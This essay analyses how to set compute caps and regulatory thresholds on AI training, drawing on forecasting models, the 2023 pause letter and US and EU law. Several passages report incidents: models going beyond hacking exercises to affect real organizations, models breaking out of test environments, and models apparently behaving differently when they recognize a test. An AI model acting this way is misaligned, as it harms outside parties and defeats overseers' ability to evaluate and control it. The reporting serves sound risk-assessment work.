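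Imagine a perfect judge reading a text one token at a time and updating the odds that a machine wrote it. The average evidence per token is L − L∞, where L is the model's loss and L∞ is the lowest loss possible, which is above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. In the version that Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, the judge stops at odds of ten to one. The length of text needed is about

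tokens = s × ln 10 / (L − L∞)

where s is a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Experiments with a family of models called Chinchilla supply the link to compute, C:

L − L∞ ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

Barnett and Besiroglu asked colleagues at Epoch for the two remaining numbers. The colleagues put the slowdown factor between about 10 and 290, and the length of text that a transformative model would have to sustain between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens. With the middle values, about 53 and 21,000, the gap in loss has to shrink to 53 × 2.3 / 21,000, or 0.0058, and the formula gives about 10^34 FLOP. Liu, working from similar assumptions, estimated that a model that could write convincing scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

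Dividing by four years of progress at threefold a year since Chinchilla gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2026 methods. The same conversion puts the middle of Cotra's distribution a little above 10^32. The formula magnifies small changes, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Doubling the required text raises the compute about 90-fold, so a range of 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for that text alone spreads the compute estimate over nearly eleven orders of magnitude.

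The central estimate is just as sensitive to the slowdown factor. Liu estimated this factor from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They guessed right 60 to 70% of the time, which implies a factor of 5 to 14. This suggests that people are better judges than Epoch's staff assumed, so a model has to imitate people more closely. A factor of 10 raises the central estimate from 10^34 to about 10^39.

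All these figures are upper bounds, because a model can become competent long before it becomes a perfect mimic, just as a program can play Go superbly in a style that nobody would mistake for a human's. If the scaling law holds, the Direct Approach therefore gives an amount of compute that would be enough. Someone setting a cap needs an amount that would not be enough, and a high upper bound does not show that a much lower cap is safe.

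### Davidson's model and AI that speeds up research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff includes a feedback effect that both methods leave out, in which AI takes over part of the research that makes AI better as it improves. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043. John Crox later reran Davidson's model with Epoch's figures for actual growth and got 2030.

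Davidson mainly forecasts a date, but the feedback also affects how long a cap stays safe. If the permitted models speed up research, the danger point falls faster as they improve, and a safety margin runs out sooner than past progress suggests. A hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years if the danger point falls threefold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold.

### The forecasts against the models of 2026

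A 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP uses more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. If methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020, that run is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above Cotra's median for the lifetime hypothesis, but less than 1/100 of the short-horizon median and about 1/400,000 of the medium-horizon median.

Models trained with roughly this much compute already do a lot of what Cotra expected of short-horizon models in 2020, which was to write routine code, find mistakes in it and help with research. By February 2026 the best models could finish some software tasks that take a person most of a day. An Anthropic staff survey that April put the average speedup from AI in coding at fourfold, although outside forecasters thought that was too high.

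None of this establishes how much compute transformative AI needs. But if it arrives within a few years, as many forecasters now expect, it will have needed far less compute than the middle of Cotra's distribution or the Direct Approach's central estimate. The amount will have been near the low end of Cotra's distribution, between the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses.

Astral Codex Ten treats the short-horizon hypothesis as refuted because models can already do tasks that take people seconds but are not yet generally intelligent. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a trained model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. She expected that some skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long tasks, and if they do, the short-horizon hypothesis remains possible.

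The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates the compute requirement from recent trends. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes three ways to estimate the effective compute this would take, by extending the trend in the length of tasks that models complete, in AI companies' revenue, or in coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The group trusts uplift most, because it is clearer how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

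In a simple version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. That fits Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

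This forecast can be converted into an amount of compute. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will rise about 60-fold in 21 months, so an Automated Coder would need about 60 times the compute of the leading models of August 2026, using the methods of that date. If those models took between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the requirement is around 10^28 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. If a cap froze training compute at its August 2026 level and methods improved threefold a year, developers could still legally train an Automated Coder in a little under four years.

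That figure is only as reliable as its inputs. The update calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and the group's website now shows an index of test results by default. Anyone setting a compute cap from these forecasts has to convert the index back into FLOP, which adds another uncertain step.

### Objections to the distributions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that the anchors had little to do with how AI would be built. He expected researchers to find a new approach that made calculations based on the old one irrelevant. Most of the progress so far has come from larger runs and steadily better methods, as Cotra assumed, which makes the objection look weaker as a criticism of her forecast than it did in 2021. It is still a good reason for caution about a cap, because a sudden advance would lower the danger point at once,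 and an average rate of progress doesn't allow for that.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and the estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be one of them. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts many of the specific criticisms but finds the method useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might come. Such limits are less useful for choosing a single compute cap to write into a treaty.

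Experts also disagree about the weights. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but she could see how someone else might say one in three. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, forecasters from a tournament on existential risk supplied their own inputs to Cotra's model. They differed from her mainly on chip prices and spending, which matter little to a cap. But they forecast a later arrival of transformative AI than the model gave with their inputs, so they apparently had doubts about the model too.

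A more basic problem is that transformative AI isn't the same thing as dangerous AI. A model could help a novice make a biological weapon without transforming the economy, and training it might take much less compute than training a transformative model. A model that was very useful in every field could also be safe. Under MIRI's broad definition of danger, forecasts of transformative AI probably put the danger point too high. The Automated Coder is a closer match to that definition, because automated AI research is one of the things MIRI wants to prevent.

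The difference between transformative and dangerous AI also weakens Cotra's argument for removing the low end of the distribution. A company that could train a transformative model would have made a lot of money, and the public would have noticed. But discovering that a model can help with a weapon earns little, so a model that already exists could have a dangerous ability that no one has noticed.

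### How the low tail determines the cap

To see what such a distribution implies for a cap, suppose that each of Cotra's hypotheses is a bell curve around its median with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This is a simplification of her curves, and it makes no allowance for what models trained since 2020 have shown. Treating transformative AI as the danger and using Cotra's weights, the chance that danger begins below a cap in 2026 is:

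| Cap (FLOP) | If methods improved 1.3-fold a year | If methods improved threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1% | 4% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 6% |
| 10^26 | 3% | 9% |
| 10^27 | 6% | 14% |

Correcting the rate of progress more than doubles the risk at every cap. At threefold progress, the middle of the distribution is still above 10^32 FLOP, at least 100,000 times the highest cap of 10^27. But the distribution is so wide that a cap of 10^27 has a 14% chance of allowing the dangerous model.

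More than three quarters of the 6% risk at 10^25 comes from the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which together have only a quarter of the weight. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes Cotra's forecast of dates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. They don't cancel out for a cap, since the risk at 10^25 falls to about 1% with the medium horizon alone.

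Raising the compute estimates for the most demanding hypotheses hardly affects the risks in the table. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that the evolution estimate may be too low by many orders of magnitude, because it counts the computation in animals' brains but not the environment they lived in. Even if that is right, no number in the table would change. But moving the evolution hypothesis's 10% probability to the lifetime hypothesis would raise the risk at 10^25 from 6% to 11%. Cotra's alternative gives a combined one-in-three probability to the long-horizon hypothesis and those that need less compute. If those hypotheses were scaled down in proportion to match it, the risk would fall to about 2.5%.

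Because the distribution is wide, the best cap is also very sensitive to V/b, the ratio of the loss from a catastrophe to the benefit of another order of magnitude of compute. At threefold progress, the hazard rises only from 0.020 per order of magnitude at 10^24 FLOP to 0.057 at 10^27, so the best cap is 10^24 if V/b is 50 and 10^27 if it is 18. Two people who accept Cotra's distribution but whose estimates of V/b differ by less than a factor of three could therefore choose caps a thousandfold apart. On the narrower illustrative curve, the ratios for the same two caps were 27 and 1.9, which differ by a factor of about 14.

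## The 2023 call to train nothing stronger than GPT-4

Forecasts of the danger point span many orders of magnitude, so a government might prefer to base its cap on what people have observed. The largest models in use have not caused a catastrophe, and a cap at their level would at least rule out anything more powerful than what has been tried. The best-known call for such a limit is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. It appeared on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

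The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter argued that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had recently said that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and limits on the growth of compute. The letter cited this remark and responded, "That point is now." During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

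"Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave reasons to stop development, and it set the limit at GPT-4 because development had reached that point. It did not claim that GPT-4 was safe, and a week of public use could not have shown that it was. Experience provides stronger evidence of safety now that people have used GPT-4 and its successors for years.

The letter sets its limit by how powerful a system is and gives no figure in FLOP. Such a limit, unlike one on compute, does not loosen as methods improve. A government that wanted a number would probably have chosen GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer using that much compute in December 2026 could train a system as powerful as one that would have needed nearly 60 times as much in March 2023.

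The pause did not happen. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with more compute than was used for GPT-4, and in 2025 xAI used about 24 times GPT-4's compute for Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute moved away from naming a model. Its 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. OpenAI and Anthropic both later reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

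### What a harmless run rules out

On the illustrative bell curve around 10^27 FLOP, there is a 25% chance that danger begins below 10^26 and another 25% chance that it begins between 10^26 and 10^27. Now suppose that a run of 10^26 FLOP has proved safe with today's methods. That removes the first 25%, and the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they add to one again:

chance that danger begins below 10^27 = (F(27) − F(26)) / (1 − F(26)) = (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 33%

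The safe run lowers the chance that a cap of 10^27 is too high from 50% to 33%. But the next tenfold step now looks slightly riskier than before, because the chance that it contains the danger point has risen from 25% to 33%. More harmless runs of the same size would hardly change these figures, because if compute and methods determine what a model can do, a second run mostly repeats the first.

In the years after the letter, developers trained models well beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe. That does not show that doing so was a good gamble, because a gamble that loses one time in three still wins most of the time.

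The estimated danger of the next step depends on the probability distribution one starts with. On the much wider distribution built from Cotra's hypotheses, a safe run at 10^26 leaves only about a 5% chance that danger begins before 10^27, because most of the probability is on far larger runs. Two people who disagreed about the next step before the safe run will therefore still disagree after it. Developers don't claim to know how dangerous the next step is either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

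### How a dangerous model can pass for safe

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed if the 10^26 model were dangerous. But testers can miss a problem that shows up only some of the time. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If the institute had stopped after three runs, it would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

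Models also increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to discount a good score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had raised the same concern about Claude Opus 4.6. It was the reviewers' main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model. Other tests have become too easy to be informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that models have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, which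 leaves the company less sure of its rating.

Even a thorough test covers a model only as it was when tested. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to strengthen a model after training, such as giving it a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount, C′, scores without it, the gain is C′/C.

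Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The extra training used around 0.1% of the original compute. LATS is a program that runs a model as an agent that tries several solutions and reflects on them. With no extra training, it improved results on a coding test more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, which is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But LATS uses about 80 times as much computation per problem.

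A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would still have let many people make GPT-4 itself stronger. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than currently looks hazardous.

Their numbers are rough, because they ran no experiments and the published benchmarks they relied on may overstate the gains. Heim and Koessler's 2024 range of 5 to 20 is similar to theirs. Gains can also be narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Developers now build many of these techniques into a model before releasing it, so a 2026 model probably has less to gain from them than GPT-4 did. The remaining uncertainty is about techniques nobody has invented yet.

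Harm may also happen or be discovered late. Someone who used a model to design a weapon might need months or years to build it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organization's system during a hacking test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic did not find out until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant batch, which staff came across while collecting records for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological weapons.

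Finally, a safe run is weaker evidence that later runs of the same size will be safe, because developers will get more out of the same compute. The table shows this effect on the same scale as stronger tools and larger runs, assuming that 10^26 FLOP is safe with today's methods and that methods improve threefold a year.

| Change since the safe run | Equivalent increase in compute | Chance of having passed the danger point |
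|---|---|---|
| Six months of better methods | 1.7 times | 7% |
| One year of better methods | 3 times | 15% |
| New tools worth a gain of 5 | 5 times | 22% |
| Two years of better methods | 9 times | 31% |
| A run ten times larger | 10 times | 33% |
| New tools worth a gain of 20 | 20 times | 44% |
| Three years of better methods | 27 times | 48% |

After two years, a cap that has stayed at 10^26 FLOP allows nearly the equivalent of a 10^27 run today, so leaving the cap alone is almost as risky as raising it tenfold now. To keep allowing only capabilities that people already have experience with, the authority would have to lower the cap to about 10^25 FLOP by then. Some measures of yearly progress already include better tools, so multiplying the rows for tools and methods together would count part of the gain twice. The rows for tools also apply to danger only if the gain is in a dangerous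 ability, since a model that gets 20 times better at arithmetic may be no closer to helping with a weapon.

### What outside reviewers could certify in 2026

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also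 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for setting a cap than the agreement itself. If current models are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the finding stops applying once a more capable model arrives. If they had credited the alignment training instead, the finding might also apply to a larger model trained the same way. The review therefore lends some support to a cap at the present level but hardly any to a cap one step higher.

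METR had far more access for its next assessment, which concerned AI's effect on AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its companion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Earlier, in February, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported that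 rating.

Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, doubts that verification is the right goal yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. She wants companies and investigators to publish much more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

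The 2023 letter called for safety beyond a reasonable doubt before anyone trained a stronger model. Reviewers applying that standard in 2026 could not have certified the models already in use. Companies don't hold themselves to that standard. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

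### The case for the anchor

Despite these weaknesses, the training compute of the largest model in use is the highest level for which there is any direct evidence. Everything above it depends on forecasts. Wide use also provides a different kind of evidence from testing, because many people try things that no tester thought of. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. But the review was written in March, before anyone knew about the January break-in by an early version of the same model.

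One can work out how good the evidence has to be. Let m be the chance that a model would have passed for safe even though it was dangerous. After a 10^26 run with no visible harm, the chance that danger begins below 10^26 is

0.25m / (0.25m + 0.75)

The chance is about 3% if m is 10% and 14% if m is 50%. If m is 100%, the harmless run provides no evidence, so the chance stays at 25%.

The earlier rule was to raise the cap until the hazard reaches b/V, the benefit of another order of magnitude of compute divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Just above 10^26 the hazard is about 0.285 per order of magnitude. Just below, it is only m times that, because the harmless run has made danger there less likely. The anchor is therefore the best cap whenever b/V lies between the two hazards, which is the same as

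3.5 < V/b < 3.5 / m

With m at 10%, the anchor is the right cap for anyone whose V/b is between 3.5 and 35. With m at 1%, the upper limit rises to 350. Someone who puts V/b at 100 and m at 10% should choose a cap of about 10^24.6 FLOP, which is below the anchor but well above the 10^23.2 that the curve gives without evidence from existing models. These figures assume that m is the same wherever danger begins, although the danger would be harder to overlook in a model far past that point.

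The formula also explains why people who fear extinction want a cap below the level of models that seem harmless. If V/b is a million, the anchor is the best cap only if m is below about 3.5 in a million, and no existing test or track record can show that m is anywhere near that low. Toxicologists similarly set limits for people well below the highest dose that did animals no visible harm.

A lower cap achieves less than the formula implies, however, because a cap on new training does not withdraw existing models. It still prevents developers from using newer methods to train stronger models with the same compute as existing ones. But it also bans new models of a size that people already know and use, so it is harder to defend to the public than a rule that only bans larger ones.

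An anchor also has to stay fixed. If "the largest run that has proved safe" moves up after every success, it sets no limit, and the steps get riskier. On the illustrative curve, the step from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP has a 33% chance of reaching the danger point. If that run proves safe, the step to 10^28 has a 50% chance.

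## American and European compute thresholds that trigger scrutiny

Someone who trusts neither forecasts nor track records could take the number for a cap from existing law. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and developers already have to count their compute against them. Exceeding these thresholds triggers scrutiny but is not prohibited.

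### What crossing each line requires

| Law | Line (FLOP) | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Tell the government about current and planned training; report security measures and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test and secure the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
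| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Law; first review of the line due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Much the same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's order introduced the first compute threshold in practice. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. Heim and Koessler noted that, by July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. The order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and one model had probably crossed it. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a separate threshold for biology made sense.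 Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a great many laboratories could cross the threshold, and researchers know little about how such tools improve with compute.

In Europe, using more than 10^25 operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also put a model below that line into the same class, for example because it has very many users. The law therefore allows for correction both when the threshold wrongly includes a model and when it wrongly leaves one out. A ban on training above the threshold could not easily allow developers to show that a model was wrongly included, because there would be no model to test.

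The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, fine companies and have a model taken off the market.

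In California and New York, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also bars large developers from developing or operating such a model in the state before filing a disclosure statement, though the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

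Other American legislators have adopted the same number. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed independent auditors, but for three years it would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks the bar on state regulation would make it harmful on balance.

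### Why 10^25 or 10^26

Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy had justified the American and European thresholds over higher or lower ones. Legislators have given reasons, but these concern which companies to cover rather than where danger begins.

Heim and Koessler explain the two thresholds by how they compare with the largest models of 2024. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 would have covered only models larger than any then in use, whose abilities were hardest to predict. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would also have covered that year's leading models, and one between 10^24 and 10^25 would have been very cautious. The American order took the first approach. The European Union took the second, and its law defines the models it targets as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

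California legislators gave their reason for the threshold in the text of SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. They accepted that smaller companies' models might later become catastrophically dangerous, and left that problem to future legislation. Compute suits this purpose because training costs rise with it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

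New York mostly followed California when it amended its RAISE Act. The amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier version also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to the National Law Review. The amended text leaves them out, which creates the same gap for distilled models as the European method of counting compute.

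On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the threshold would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. That overstates the gap for any run on the public record, since the largest, Grok 4, used about half that much. A revenue test would address most of his objection, but it would also excuse a small company with a dangerous model from the heavier duties.

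### Why a trigger and a ban belong at different levels

If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold that triggers scrutiny, its developer faces paperwork and tests, whereas a ban at that threshold would prevent the model from being trained. A trigger only has to pick out models worth examining, because the tests that follow can separate the dangerous from the harmless. No tests follow a ban, so whoever sets its compute threshold must decide in advance how much compute is too dangerous.

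The earlier rule for a cap can be adapted to put numbers on this. Under that rule, an authority raises a ban until the hazard reaches b/V, the benefit of more compute divided by the loss from a catastrophe. For a trigger, let s be the cost of testing all the models in one order of magnitude, and q the share of dangerous models that tests would catch in time. Extending the trigger downward costs s per order of magnitude, and if danger begins in the added range, it saves qV on average. The authority should therefore lower the trigger until the hazard has fallen to

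s / (qV)

Suppose that a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, that the models in one order of magnitude are worth $100 billion, that testing them costs $1 billion, and that tests catch half of the dangerous ones. All four figures are invented. The ban then belongs where the hazard is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the trigger where it is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.002. On the illustrative curve, with its best guess of 10^27 FLOP, this gives:

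| | Trigger | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of covering one order of magnitude of harmless models | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Best level (FLOP) | 10^22.3 | 10^24.8 |
| Chance that danger begins below it | 0.1% | 7% |

The best compute threshold for triggering scrutiny is about 300 times lower than the best threshold for a ban. Setting the trigger at 10^26 instead of 10^22.3 would save less than $4 billion in testing but add about $126 billion in expected losses from dangerous models that would go untested.

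This makes low triggers look slightly better than they are, because far more developers train small models than large ones. If testing costs $1 billion per order of magnitude around 10^25 FLOP, and ten times more for each order of magnitude below that, the best trigger rises to about 10^23.8. That is still below the ban and more than an order of magnitude below the European threshold. An agency also needs people to read the reports. The European unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they must choose between reading ten reports carefully and a thousand badly, a higher trigger may catch more dangerous models.

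Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. They compare compute thresholds to screening levels in other fields. In American ecological risk assessments, for instance, assessors use the concentration of a contaminant to decide whether to examine a site more closely, then use what they find to decide what to do next. For AI, they would let regulators use a compute threshold to require a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, as long as the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

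### Hooker's case against fixed numbers

Hooker thinks any fixed threshold will work badly because the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly. Regulators would get too many reports if the threshold were too low, and it would be "decorative" if it were too high. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on a public leaderboard than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Better data and training methods explain much of this. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which can make the model considerably more capable.

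Some of the examples are weaker than they look, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than its size suggests. Heim and Koessler accept that comparing an old model with a new one also shows that methods have improved. They reply that a developer can't deliberately use better methods to get around a threshold, since such methods are not available on demand. They think Hooker identifies real problems but misdescribes the laws, which use compute to decide who gets examined and not to judge how dangerous a model is.

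That defends a trigger fairly well. In the example, setting the trigger ten times too low wastes about $1 billion, so regulators can be imprecise. Setting a cap ten times too low wastes nearly $100 billion, and setting it too high may permit a catastrophe. Hooker was writing about triggers, but her criticism applies more strongly to caps, because a cap relies on the prediction she says nobody can make.

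She also objected that the laws did not specify how to count training compute, which left loopholes. Legislators and regulators have since closed some of those loopholes. The Commission has published its counting method, and California and New York both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that is reset each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile threshold would continue to cover the most advanced models without new legislation. But developers could not be sure before training whether their model would exceed it, and California has told its Department of Technology to favor definitions that let developers know in advance. The index has the same problem, because any measure based on a model's performance has to wait until the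 model exists. A percentile would not work as a cap, because it would rise whenever everyone trained larger models.

Heim and Koessler agree that thresholds have to change, and suggest that regulators check theirs every few months. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold. Evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is growth in the number of companies that can afford to cross it, although raising it for that reason means accepting more risk. They add that the rate at which methods improve is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. The same is true of a cap, but an authority would need evidence that defenses were keeping up before it relied on them.

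### A low trigger with a ban above it

An authority does not have to choose between the two. The treaty proposals discussed earlier all combine them, with monitoring or registration starting two or three orders of magnitude below the ban, as in MIRI's monitored band from 10^22 to 10^24. If tests catch some of the dangerous models that the ban allows, the expected loss from permitting another step shrinks from V to (1 − q)V, and the ban can sit higher. With the same invented costs, and assuming that the authority stops further scaling once tests find danger, the best ban depends on q as follows:

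| Share of dangerous models that tests catch in time | Best ban (FLOP) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24.8 | 7% |
| Half | 10^25.5 | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 10^28.5 | 8% |

With tests that catch nine in ten, the ban is above every known training run, so it has little effect. The chance of catastrophe stays about the same because the authority uses the better tests to allow larger models. If it left the ban at 10^24.8 instead, tests that catch half would cut the risk to under 4%. This would block some valuable models, and by these figures that loss outweighs the added safety, but an authority that distrusted its estimate of q might still prefer it.

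Good tests change the best ban much less for someone who fears extinction. With V/b at a million, tests that catch nine in ten raise it only from 10^19.5 to 10^20.2 on the illustrative curve. The tests would have to be nearly perfect to replace the ban.

In practice, q may be low because it counts only the dangers that someone finds in time. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the European Union learned of this from a company's blog post. Testing also comes after training, when a thief could already have copied the model. Independent audits like those in the federal draft might raise q, but they would not prevent theft before testing.

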